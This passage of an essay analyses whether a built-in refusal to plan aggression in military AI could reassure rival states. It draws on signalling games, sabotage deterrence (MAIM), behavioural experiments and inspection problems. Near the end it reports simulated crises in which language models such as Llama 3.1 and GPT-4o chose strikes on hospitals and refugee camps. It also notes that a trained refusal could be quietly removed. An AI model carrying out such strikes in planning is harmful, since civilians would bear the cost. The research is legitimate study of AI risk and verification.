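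2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, meaning a war to stop the other side from becoming too strong. If it does, the game ends.
3. If there is no war, the leading state gains its advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival.

In the first version of the game, the signal ties the leading state's hands, so m is the penalty it will suffer if it dominates the rival. Patell and Guest use only letters, so the numbers here and the arithmetic that follows are added for illustration. Suppose that each side loses 10 in a war (c), an aggressive state gains 50 from dominating the rival (V_D), and the rival loses 100 if dominated (V_B).

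| What happens | Restrained leading state | Aggressive leading state | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rival starts a preventive war | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| The leading state dominates the rival | −m | 50 − m | −100 |
| The leading state leaves its advantage unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the rival is worried enough to attack unless it sees a signal, and the penalty on offer is 40. An aggressive state that accepts this penalty will still dominate the rival at the third step, because it gains 50 − 40 = 10. With a penalty of 50, it would gain nothing by doing so. In general, the penalty m must be at least the value of domination, V_D, to deter an aggressive state. When this condition holds, the rival can safely stay at peace with either type of state.

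The rival still learns nothing about which type it faces. An aggressive state that refuses the penalty gets a war and loses 10. If it accepts, it gets at least 0, even if the penalty is 1,000, because it can always choose not to use its advantage. Both types therefore accept a penalty of any size. The deterrence model is right that a rival should not take acceptance as a sign of good intentions, but a large enough penalty keeps the peace even if the state is aggressive.

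Sunk costs do worse. Suppose m is now a fee that the leading state pays at the start, such as the cost of a huge testing programme for its constraint. A restrained state ends up with −m if it pays and −10 if it does not, because the rival then attacks, so it will pay up to 10. An aggressive state that pays ends up with 50 − m, so it will pay up to 60. Any fee high enough to put off the aggressor is therefore much too high for the restrained state, and between 10 and 60 only the aggressor would pay. In Kydd's setting, hostile and benign states valued trust equally, but here the aggressor values it more because peace gives it the chance to dominate. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state pays them whether or not it attacks.

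Patell and Guest find one case in which the two types behave differently. Suppose an aggressive state fears leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might catch up and become a threat. Call this loss r. If the state accepts the penalty m, it can either dominate, for 50 − m, or hold back, for −r. It will refuse the penalty and go to war, for −10, only if neither option is better. So m must be at least 60, and the aggressor must rate an unused lead as at least as bad as war. A patient aggressor that expects to keep its lead would not meet the second condition. Even if the types separated, there would be no peace, because the aggressive state would reveal itself by refusing and the rival would then attack. Sunk costs would still not separate the types, since a fee costs an aggressor the same whether it dominates or holds back.

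It is unclear whether anyone could impose a penalty of 50 on a state with a decisive advantage. Governments mostly hold one another to their promises through future dealings, and Patell and Guest point out that a dominant state might no longer need those dealings. They think it would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of prospering alongside everyone else, but probably not enough to deter it. The penalty also has to be large at the third step, when the state decides what to do with its advantage. If a penalty is worth 60 when the two sides agree on it but only 30 after years of AI-driven growth, an aggressor will accept it and then dominate the rival anyway.

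### How doubt helps

So far the rival has been certain that a decisive advantage is coming. If it is uncertain, it needs much less reassurance. Without any signal, the rival must choose between losing 10 in a war and risking a loss of 100 through domination. The expected losses are equal when the risk of domination is 10%, so the rival holds off if it puts the risk at 10% or less.

The leading state will dominate its rival only if it gains a decisive advantage and wants to use it. If the rival accepts a 10% risk of domination and thinks the advantage is only 30% likely, it will tolerate a one-in-three chance that the leading state is aggressive, because a third of 30% is 10%.

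| How likely the rival thinks a decisive advantage is | Largest chance of aggression it tolerates |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% or less | Any |

If a rival is unsure whether the other state has the advantage, even an unreliable constraint can prevent war. Suppose the rival thinks that the advantage is 30% likely and that the other state is as likely to be aggressive as not. The risk of facing an aggressive state with the advantage is then 15%, which is enough for the rival to go to war. If the rival also believes that an anti-aggression constraint has one chance in three of holding, the risk falls to 10% and it can wait. If it were certain of the advantage, it would have to think the constraint 80% likely to hold to reach the same 10% risk. Patell and Guest also note that the reassurance may only need to be temporary, because the rival might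 expect to catch up.

A rival has grounds to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also cites others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived. But uncertainty can also frighten a government. It can't count AI systems as it counts missiles, and tests of their capabilities are unreliable, so it may overestimate a rival's lead as easily as underestimate it. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

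The rival may also have less doubt that the lead will become decisive as the lead becomes visible. If the rival came to think a decisive advantage 90% likely, it would tolerate only an 11% chance of aggression. The leading state therefore needs to reassure the rival less if it adopts a constraint early than if it adopts one after a breakthrough.

A gesture of restraint can make a rival more certain that a decisive advantage is coming. Patell and Guest propose reforms to Special Access Programs, the American system for protecting the most secret weapons projects. The Pentagon could let more members of Congress see these projects, or declare that it would use AI-derived weapons developed under them only to respond to aggression. Such a declaration comes close to an anti-aggression constraint. Patell and Guest admit that it might also suggest to rivals that the weapons are on the way, though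 they expect the benefits to outweigh this risk. Suppose the declaration lowered a rival's estimate of the chance of American aggression from a third to a quarter but raised its estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 30% to 50%. The risk the rival sees, which is the product of the two, would rise from 10% to 12.5%, making war more likely.

All these figures depend on how much the rival would lose in a war. If it lost 60 in a nuclear war, it would accept up to a 60% risk of domination before attacking. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

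### When the leaders change

The same threshold applies when the rival trusts the present government but not its successors. Suppose the rival is sure that today's leaders are restrained and that the decisive advantage is coming, but fears that the government will turn aggressive before it arrives. The rival prefers war if it puts the chance of such a change above c/V_B, which is 10% with the numbers used here. A 3% chance each year adds up to about 9% over three years and 11% over four, so the rival would wait if the advantage were three years away but would prefer war if it were four years away.

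Patell and Guest use this reasoning to show that an agreement based on tied hands can break down, but this also requires assuming that the new leaders want domination more than the penalty was meant to allow for, or can avoid the penalty. Otherwise, a penalty at least as large as the gain from domination leaves even an aggressive government with no reason to dominate anyone. Changes of leadership do more damage to signals that only show what the present leaders want. For example, Patell and Guest propose appointing officials with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty, but those officials will leave office. Regular diplomacy could renew the reassurance under each new government, though a constraint that bound every government would not need renewing.

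### Yoder's three barriers

Brandon Yoder, who ran the experiments with Haynes, explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) that states find it harder to show goodwill than resolve because reassurance faces three barriers that threats mostly avoid. Each barrier affects an AI that refuses only aggression in a different way.

The first barrier is the power shift problem. A rising state's threat to fight is believable because it will be even more willing to fight when it is stronger, but it may be cooperating only because it is weak. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had done little to challenge the American-led order. Some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have behaved the same way, since cooperation let its economy grow without opposition. The United States hedged with competitive policies short of war.

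An anti-aggression constraint could be more reassuring than China's good behaviour, because it would limit the source of the growing power. Joining a trade organisation does not restrict how a country later uses its wealth. But if a state's strength comes from its AI, and that AI still refuses to plan an invasion when it is ten times as capable, the state gives up more offensive power as its lead grows. This works only if the constraint also covers successor models and the weapons that AI helps to invent.

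Yoder's second barrier is that most signals of goodwill harm even the honest states that send them. A country that cuts its army to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against all the others. A leader who wins the public over to pacifism creates the same problem, because voters would then oppose force against any country, including a dangerous one. Peaceful states therefore prefer mild gestures, which hostile states can copy. A state with a resolute public can threaten its enemies without harming itself, since it never suffers the consequences of backing down. Promises of peace have no widely available equivalent, because voters may not mind a broken one, and allies will punish it only if they disapprove of the breach and could manage without their protector.

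An AI that refuses only aggression performs best against this barrier, because it leaves its owner's defences against third countries intact. But if a third country is massing troops, the state may want to strike first, and the AI may not treat the preparations as provocation. Inspections are another risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) records the common objection that openness can reveal military weaknesses to an adversary. The state also could not be sure that what one rival's inspectors learned would stay with that rival.

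A limit that is safe for honest states to adopt is also safer for hostile ones, which is the drawback that appeared in Kydd's game. Yoder expects the same problem when defensive weapons are efficient and easy to tell from offensive ones, because many hostile states would rely on them too and only the most hostile would stand out.

The third barrier is that a rival often cannot tell which issue explains a state's behaviour. China may want control of the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, command of shipping routes or national identity. American officials would worry much more about some of these motives than others, and a hostile China would have good reason to claim a harmless one. In the 1930s Nazi Germany reassured other powers by claiming that it wanted only to unite ethnic Germans. The same ambiguity hurts benign states. The United States quarrelled with Britain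 in the Western Hemisphere during the nineteenth century, but once the United States got its way in those disputes, the two countries' aims turned out to be largely compatible.

A refusal to attack anyone seems to avoid this problem, because it applies whatever the motive. But a rival that cared most about trade rules would learn little from it, because it would show nothing about economic pressure. The ambiguity would also return in how aggression is defined. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so a Chinese system that refused to attack other states might treat an invasion of the island as a domestic operation. The assurance to Washington would then be true, but it would not cover the war Washington feared most.

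Yoder leaves open the possibility of reassurance. He mentions that the worried state could keep up limited opposition whatever the rising state does. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be peaceful, since good behaviour cannot win complete acceptance. With AI, the rival would welcome the constraint but keep a modest programme of its own.

### Penalties that the leading state cannot escape

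Patell and Guest look for penalties that do not rely on voters or allies, such as depositing AI chips abroad. In their game, a deposit, like any other penalty, must be worth at least as much as domination to deter an aggressor. They have no firm answer on how large it should be, and a deposit large enough to deter may be more than politicians would accept. Economic growth makes this worse, because a sum that looks enormous today may not matter to a country with powerful AI. They speculate that a state could increase the deposit as its economy grew, or hand over things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.

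Chips have an advantage over artefacts as a deposit because losing them would also weaken the attacker. Suppose the host country could seize them early enough to cut the gain from domination from 50 to 25. A deposit worth 25 would then be enough. But the aggressor might use its new power to take the chips back. As a partial answer, Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, which would force the aggressor to strike the victim and the host at the same time. A suitable host would be hard to find, because a country friendly to the leading state might hesitate to act, while one friendly to the rival might seize the chips without good cause.

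An automatic penalty removes the host's discretion, but someone must still decide whether people can override it. With an override like the Security Council's vote in the Iran agreement, a dominant state might be able to cancel its own punishment. Without one, a false alarm could shut down a country's most important data centres, and an enemy might cause that alarm by faking an attack. Patell and Guest compare this with hiding a real attack from an active shield. They suspect that forging an authenticated message is harder than jamming a signal, but that deceiving radar or earthquake sensors may be easier than hiding from them.

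The leading state could also build new AI systems outside the scheme. Patell and Guest suggest that the penalty might apply to building such systems as well as to attacking, though they regard this as much more speculative. They note that a cruder, hand-operated switch may already exist. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States. If that access can serve as a switch, the rival controls it without the leading state's agreement.

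People who accept the deterrence model have another reason to worry about all such mechanisms, because a state that can bind itself convincingly can expect others to demand that it do so. Patell and Guest think respect for sovereignty might be a reasonable demand, but they worry that adversaries could use the same tools to extract commitments the United States should refuse.

### Removing the option to dominate

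Patell and Guest call a measure that makes domination impossible, or nearly so, a foreclosure guarantee. If an aggressive state could not use its advantage, it would have no choice to make at the third step of their game, and growing power and new leaders would matter much less. An anti-aggression constraint would be a foreclosure guarantee if its owner could not remove it and it covered every system and every successor.

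The rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knew about could not or would not help to dominate it, and that there were no others. Engineers would have to make both claims checkable, but Fujimoto and Benz say there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The electronic locks that nuclear-armed states put on their weapons to stop unauthorised use are only a partial precedent. Patell and Guest take them as evidence that credible locks are feasible, but these locks restrain individual officers, while the state holds the codes.

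Even an incomplete guarantee could help. Patell and Guest argue that it may be enough if an attempted first strike would probably fail while a defensive operation would probably succeed. Suppose that a constraint cut an aggressor's chance of successful domination to 40%, and that failure meant an ordinary war with a loss of 10. On average, the attempt would gain 20 and lose 6, for a net gain of 14, so a penalty of 14 would deter the aggressor, where one of 50 was necessary before. This is the strongest argument for combining measures that are each too weak alone. A constraint that a determined government could bypass with difficulty, together with a modest deposit abroad, might deter as well as a much larger deposit.

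### Threatening sabotage instead

Rivals could also try to manage without trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that states will disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

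A state would begin with espionage. It could then secretly degrade a rival's system, for instance by bribing an insider to tamper with the training data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that cyberattacks would usually be enough. They doubt that moving data centres underground would protect a state, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage the site while it was being built.

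Patell and Guest's game shows how the option of sabotage would affect reassurance. If sabotage reduced the rival's payoff by only 2 and was sure to work, the rival would use it whenever it put the risk of domination above 2%, compared with 10% when its only option was war. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would be 4%. A rival that could use sabotage would be harder to reassure than one that could only go to war, though each attack would do less damage.

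Sabotage has its own problems with stability. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side must be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues add that, because cyberattacks can be secret, a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

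An anti-aggression constraint fits awkwardly with this strategy. Bombing a data centre because of what its owner might do later is an unprovoked attack, so a constrained system should refuse to plan it. Whether it should refuse to corrupt a rival's training data depends on the constraint's wording. The constraint would still allow the system to defend its own state's data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to remain vulnerable to each other. They propose an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. An AI that blocked every act of sabotage would, like a complete missile shield, leave rivals with no protection except its refusal to attack.

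The constraint would also address only one of the two dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act on. A rival may fear that the leading state will use its AI for conquest, or that it will lose control of the AI. A promise not to attack would not ease the second fear, so a peaceful government racing to build a superintelligence could still provoke sabotage.

The threat of sabotage might nevertheless make restraint more likely. Yoder argues that a state tries to reassure other states only if they can protect themselves in ways that hurt it, so a leading state with invulnerable data centres would have little reason to accept limits. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and protect a facility's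 secrets by reporting only whether it was complying. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage would have a reason to admit the inspectors.

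## Experiments with people and with language models

The signalling models assume that governments draw sensible conclusions from their rivals' actions. Kydd's game can show how large a limit must be for only a benign state to accept it, but the limit won't reassure rival officials who misread it or have already decided not to believe it. Historians struggle to check how well officials read such signals because they seldom know for certain which governments were benign. Laboratory experimenters do know, because they assign the motives.

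### Kydd's game played for money

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at an experimental economics laboratory at Purdue University. Their 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, each attended one of 18 sessions and played between 24 and 43 games, which gave 8,046 observations.

For each game, a computer paired two players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but knew only the probability that the other player was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Payments followed the payoff table given earlier, with round-two payoffs converted to amounts between $0 and $1. The round-one weight α took six values from 0.2 to 2.

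Between rounds, players saw each other's choices and guessed each other's type, earning 50 cents for a correct guess. They also stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. These answers helped Yoder and Haynes distinguish players who thought their partner was hostile from players who thought their partner was benign but were still afraid to cooperate.

Cooperation became a stronger sign of benign intent as the stakes rose, as Kydd's theory implies. Hostile players cooperated much less often once α rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players cooperated about equally often at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If half the players were benign, which is the average of the three trust levels, a benign player was at most one and a half times as likely to cooperate as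 a hostile one at the lowest stakes, and more than five times as likely at the highest.

A cooperative move at high stakes raised receivers' trust more than one at lower stakes. If both players had cooperated in round one at high stakes, benign players were also more willing to cooperate in round two. Pairs of benign players did best at medium stakes, because cooperation at low stakes was weak evidence that a player was benign, and too few players risked it at high stakes. This fits the earlier argument that a limit on military AI can be too small or too large to reassure rivals.

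### When two benign players still fight

The sizes of these effects are much less encouraging, even though Yoder and Haynes deliberately made the test easy for the theory. Under Kydd's model, benign players should have cooperated in round one in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and two benign players should always have cooperated in round two in 14 of the 18. With all trust levels combined, the success rate for benign pairs peaked at just over 40%, when the stakes (α) were 0.6. Under the best conditions, with trust at two thirds and stakes at 1, it reached 54%. When trust was one third, 60–80% of benign pairs ended in conflict, with at least one player defecting in round two, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1.

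Neither player in those pairs could gain by exploiting the other, so whatever went wrong between them came from doubt about the other player. This supports the spiral model's central claim that such doubt can cause conflict even when neither side is greedy.

The failure rate for pairs makes individual players look more fearful than they were. If the two players in a pair decide independently, 54% of pairs will succeed when about 73% of players cooperate, because 0.73 × 0.73 is roughly 0.54. Nearly half of the pairs then fail even though only about a quarter of the players don't cooperate.

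Many of the players who defected could have expected to earn more by cooperating. Yoder and Haynes worked out when a benign player should have cooperated in round one, given how the other subjects behaved, and found that benign players defected in 43.4% of those cases. With trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, for example, a player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in round one and 65 cents by defecting.

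Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that dislike of risk may explain some of this, but the players' guesses suggest another cause as well. In the conditions where cooperating made sense, players who had cooperated in round one raised their trust by 0.254 on average after seeing their partner cooperate, while players who had defected raised it by only 0.189. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for the cooperators.

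Yoder and Haynes connect these players with offensive realism, which holds that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and so must prepare for the worst. They reject it as an account of how rational states behave, since a rational player would not ignore an informative signal. But they think it may describe how some people behave, and those people make cooperation harder for everyone else. In round two, a benign player breaks even when the partner has a 50% chance of cooperating. If all benign players cooperate, a player needs to be only 50% sure that the partner is benign. If only 70% of them do, the player needs to be 71% sure. If fewer than half do, cooperating is not justified even when the player is certain that the partner is benign. A government could thus accept that an anti-aggression constraint proved its rival's good intentions and still keep arming, because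 it doubted that the rival would cooperate.

The experiment provides less evidence about the deterrence model, because Kydd's game does not include the danger of looking weak that the model describes. The experimenters paid the hostile players to be greedy, so the players' behaviour cannot show how common greedy states are. Many hostile players did feign goodwill in round one, when the stakes were low, which supports a suspicion that believers in the deterrence model would share.

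Kydd's formula may also recommend too large a first step when the other side is wary. In preliminary trials, which used only the lowest level of trust, reassurance worked best at smaller stakes than the theory implied, but it worked so rarely that Yoder and Haynes added higher levels of trust to the main experiment. However, a smaller first step is weaker evidence of good intentions.

### What students can show about governments

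The students in this game risked only cents on strangers, but Yoder and Haynes argue that the direction of their results should still apply to officials. If students are less rational than experienced policymakers, they should stray further from the theory, yet as a group they responded to trust and stakes as it predicts. The same reasoning weakens the discouraging half of the findings, because officials who reason better than students might cooperate more, and 54% might be too low an estimate for them.

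Yoder and Haynes give two reasons to doubt that officials would do much better. Their subjects came from a highly ranked economics programme and were probably quicker than most people to grasp the incentives. The subjects also behaved much the same at the end of a session as at the start, so practice did not make them less pessimistic. Other evidence is mixed. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz found in 2006 that undergraduates and military officers made different choices and searched for information differently. Yoder and Haynes reply that officers may also differ from civilian policymakers, and that the 2006 subjects responded to realistic stories, where background knowledge matters more than in an abstract game. A large body of survey research suggests that elites and the public usually react to experimental treatments in similar ways.

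Reassurance was easier in the experiment than in real diplomacy in some ways and harder in others. Players saw exactly what their partner had done, whereas a government would have to take much of a rival's AI constraint on trust. Players also faced no threat from a third country, and none could secretly keep an uncooperative option in reserve. On the other hand, they could not talk to each other, and they had a new partner in each game. Governments can explain themselves, bargain over the size of a first step, and try again with the same partner next year. These differences do not cancel out, so the 54% figure cannot serve as a forecast for Washington and Beijing. The experiment is better evidence that costlier signals persuade people more, though less than they should.

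Governments also make decisions in groups, and groups may be harder to persuade than individuals. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer and other researchers tested how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve. Groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when given new information. Judgements of peaceful intent could work differently. If they work the same way, a constraint on military AI announced after twenty years of rivalry would reach a cabinet whose view of its rival was already hard to change.

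### Hawks, doves and the reading of a signal

Unlike the partner in Yoder and Haynes's game, real rivals have a nationality, history and ideology, and people judge their actions in light of existing opinions. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used a survey experiment in *The Price of Peace* to study this bias in how people interpret signals of reassurance. The bias, called motivated reasoning, leads people to readily accept evidence that suits their beliefs and look for faults in evidence that does not.

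In Kydd's model, everyone who sees a costly gesture agrees on its cost, and therefore on what it proves. Motivated reasoning breaks that assumption. Suppose that China published an anti-aggression constraint and let foreign engineers test it. An American dove who already thought that China mainly wanted to be left alone would take the tests as confirmation, while a hawk would ask about the systems that the engineers had not seen. The same report would reassure the dove more than the hawk, though the dove needed reassurance less. The evidence could even widen their disagreement.

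Hawks' views matter more here because their fear drives the arming. Their objections are also often reasonable. As earlier sections showed, there are good grounds for worrying about hidden copies, successors and limits that the owner can remove, and a hawk who raises these worries is acting in line with the signalling models. An outsider cannot easily tell a hawk who would accept better evidence from one who would find a new objection each time. One practical test is to ask hawks, before any inspection, what result would change their minds.

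Yoder and Haynes likewise conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, so the effect of a signal depends on who holds office when it arrives. Their example is the first Trump administration, which expressed high confidence that China was hostile and based its policy on that view, even though experts disagreed widely about China's intentions. The same Chinese gesture might have been better received in Washington four years earlier or later. A constraint that stays in force through several changes of government in the rival state therefore has more chances to find a receptive one. This is a modest argument for locks and institutions over gestures tied to a summit.

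### Do audiences punish a broken promise of peace?

The value of a published pledge depends on audience costs, but most research on these concerns leaders who threaten to fight and then back down. Experimenters disagree about whether the public minds when a leader promises peace and then fights.

In a 2015 experiment by Jack Levy and colleagues, American respondents disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after committing to stay out. Quek also reported, in a 2017 experiment, that domestic audiences punished a leader who violated a commitment to peace. Makito Takei and Philip Paolino repeated the study by Levy and colleagues in 2023 and did not find the effect. They suggested that it may depend on the time and the context.

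Yoder cites the failed replication against both of the earlier results, although Takei and Paolino were repeating the experiment by Levy and colleagues. His other objection, which applies to both, is that the experiments imitate a crisis, in which a leader couples a promise with a threat, as in "give way and we will not attack." An anti-aggression constraint is a standing promise with no threat attached, and it has to last for decades. Yoder takes from Fearon the point that tied hands suit short crises better than long-term promises. In a crisis, the leader who makes a promise is normally the one who would have to break it. Over decades, a successor would be the one to break it, and voters may not hold successors to promises they never made. Yoder reads the experiments as showing that audiences punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

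Citizens' stated concerns give some reason for more hope. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency will damage their country's reputation, while doves worry about looking belligerent. A president who broke a public promise not to attack would offend both groups. Patell and Guest doubted, however, that this displeasure would survive a quick and successful war.

Foreigners might instead penalize a state that breaks its commitments. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro gave Americans a scenario about the islands that China and Japan both claim in the East China Sea. Respondents who learned that China had violated earlier commitments in another dispute rated its assurances about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale. However, the version in which China had broken its commitments also described it as more aggressive in the past, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression.

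*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* reports a May 2024 experiment in which 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup broke the country's earlier commitment to "peaceful rise" (China) or military restraint (Japan). Everyone read about the same kind of buildup, so any difference between the halves came from the broken promise rather than the buildup itself.

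Respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4. For China, the reminder lowered the average by 0.40, and the share who said they were likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and that share fell by five points, which could have been chance. This was a demanding test because the respondents lived in a third country, the story contained no crisis, and the breach was vague.

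The penalty was smaller when the survey asked about behaviour rather than belief. It asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, would work with the country's government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a clear penalty, and none showed a larger penalty for China than for Japan. Americans who believed China less were about as willing to work with it as before.

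| Experiment | Who judged whom | Promise | Did a breach cost anything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy and colleagues | The public, its own president | To stay out of a conflict | Yes |
| Quek | The public, its own leader | To keep the peace | Yes |
| Takei and Paolino | Repeat of Levy and colleagues | To stay out of a conflict | Not detectably |
| Cebul and colleagues | Americans, China | Peace if the other side gives way | Yes, in credibility |
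| *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* | Americans, China and Japan | General commitments to peace or restraint | Yes in credibility, especially for China; little in willingness to cooperate |

These results contradict each other less than they first seem to. Breaking a promise of peace makes a state less believable abroad, at least to people who already regard it as a rival. It is much less clear that anyone then acts on that distrust, which matters because a signal that ties leaders' hands needs a penalty they will feel.

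The gap between how Americans judged a rival and how they judged an ally, Japan, suggests that foreign publics might do little to hold the United States to its own constraint. If Washington dropped its promise, the publics best able to hurt it would be those of its allies, who would be judging a friend. Some of them might welcome a stronger protector. People in rival states would judge more harshly, but they have less cooperation to withdraw. This is a guess, because the survey covered only Americans.

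A breach of an AI constraint would also be much harder to see than a military buildup, which shows up in budgets, shipyards and satellite photographs. Engineers could quietly remove a trained refusal, and voters and allies would have no reason to object until the attack came. By then they would be judging a war, and the broken promise would be one grievance among many. This is another reason to make any change to the constraint public, so that people could punish it before the fighting started.

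A penalty for breaking a promise reassures a rival only if the rival expects voters to impose it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked members of a threatened public whether they thought the threatening state's citizens would punish a leader who backed down. The same question applies to promises of restraint. To be reassured by this penalty, Beijing would have to believe that American voters cared about a promise made to China.

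### Simulated crises between language models

Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models, which can replay a crisis many times at little expense. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each crisis, a single model played six invented countries with roles such as status-quo power or revisionist power (a state that wants to change the existing order).

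Each run began with the same aerial conflict, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every country wrote its private reasoning and chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Another model then summarised the turn for the players before the next one began.

Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, which the laws of war forbid. He also counted strikes on "dual-use" targets such as bridges, ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces and may or may not be lawful to attack.

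| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Six countries could each take three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 choices in a run, so even Llama 3.1 chose civilian targets less than 2% of the time. Only the difference between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant. All three models became more destructive as the crisis went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in a strike on each civilian or dual-use target. The average estimate for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

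The simulations cannot show whether restraint invites attack. Drinkall measured what the models struck, but did not compare outcomes for the more peaceful countries with outcomes for the others. The crisis also began with fighting under way, so the results concern conduct in a war more than the decision to start one. To test the deterrence model, researchers could put one country under an anti-aggression constraint, leave its neighbours unconstrained, and tell them about the constraint in half the runs. They could then check whether the neighbours attacked that country more often when they knew.

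Drinkall contrasts his method with that of Mavi and colleagues, who in 2025 gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and checked whether they refused. He argues that refusing explicit orders is helpful but may not be enough, because trouble can build up over a series of decisions. An anti-aggression constraint could have the same weakness. A system that always refused explicit requests to plan an unprovoked invasion might still arrive at one through many smaller choices, each of which looked like a response to the last. Inspectors who tested the system only with single questions would not detect this problem.

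Testing a system in only one setting could mislead a rival state's inspectors. In otherwise identical scenarios, Gemini 2.5 chose dual-use strikes about 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. Drinkall treats such regional differences cautiously because there were only ten runs for each model and region. Even so, a Chinese inspector would want to see an American system tested on a crisis over Taiwan.

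These games are weak evidence about states, and Drinkall himself gives several of the reasons. Half of the 30 actions were strikes of some kind, which may have nudged the models towards violence. He did not compare the models with human players, so it is unknown whether officers given the same list would have done better. Developers have since replaced all three models with more capable ones. Drinkall also cites the wargaming scholar John Emery's argument that abstract, computer-assisted games tend to escalate because they hide the harm the moves would do to people.

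The design also leaves out the uncertainty about other states' intentions that creates a security dilemma. Each of Drinkall's countries received profiles of all the others, and the simulation did not include uncertain information. A country that has read a description of its neighbour's ambitions is much less uncertain about them than Britain was in 1909. One model also played all six governments, so if they escalated together, the cause might be a quirk of that model. Real governments have different histories, institutions and leaders. Some researchers have had models re-enact the world wars, but a model's training data usually includes how those wars ended. Drinkall kept his countries anonymous so that the models would not simply reproduce expectations about real ones.

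Simulations are better evidence about AI systems than about states, which may matter if commanders start to take the systems' advice. Thunderforge, an American military project that Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril won in 2025, is meant to draft operational plans and simulate possible courses of action automatically, starting with the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A planning staff could tell such a system about a rival's anti-aggression constraint and ask what the rival would do next. If the system tended to treat restraint as weakness or a trick, its advice could lead its owners into a gamble or an escalatory spiral that neither government's officials would have chosen unaided. Researchers can test for that tendency by giving a model the same crisis with and without the rival's constraint and comparing the plans it recommends.

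## How rivals have read restraint in the past

Unlike players in a laboratory, officials judging a real rival's restraint work from partial reports, have long memories and often disagree with one another. Their minutes, memoirs and intelligence estimates show what they concluded and sometimes why. The best-documented cases come from the Cold War, when Soviet leaders tried several times to convince Washington that they did not plan to attack.

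### Gorbachev's signals, 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted to spend less on arms. That August he suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing and treated the offer as propaganda. American officials said Moscow had just finished a busy series of tests and could start again whenever it liked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

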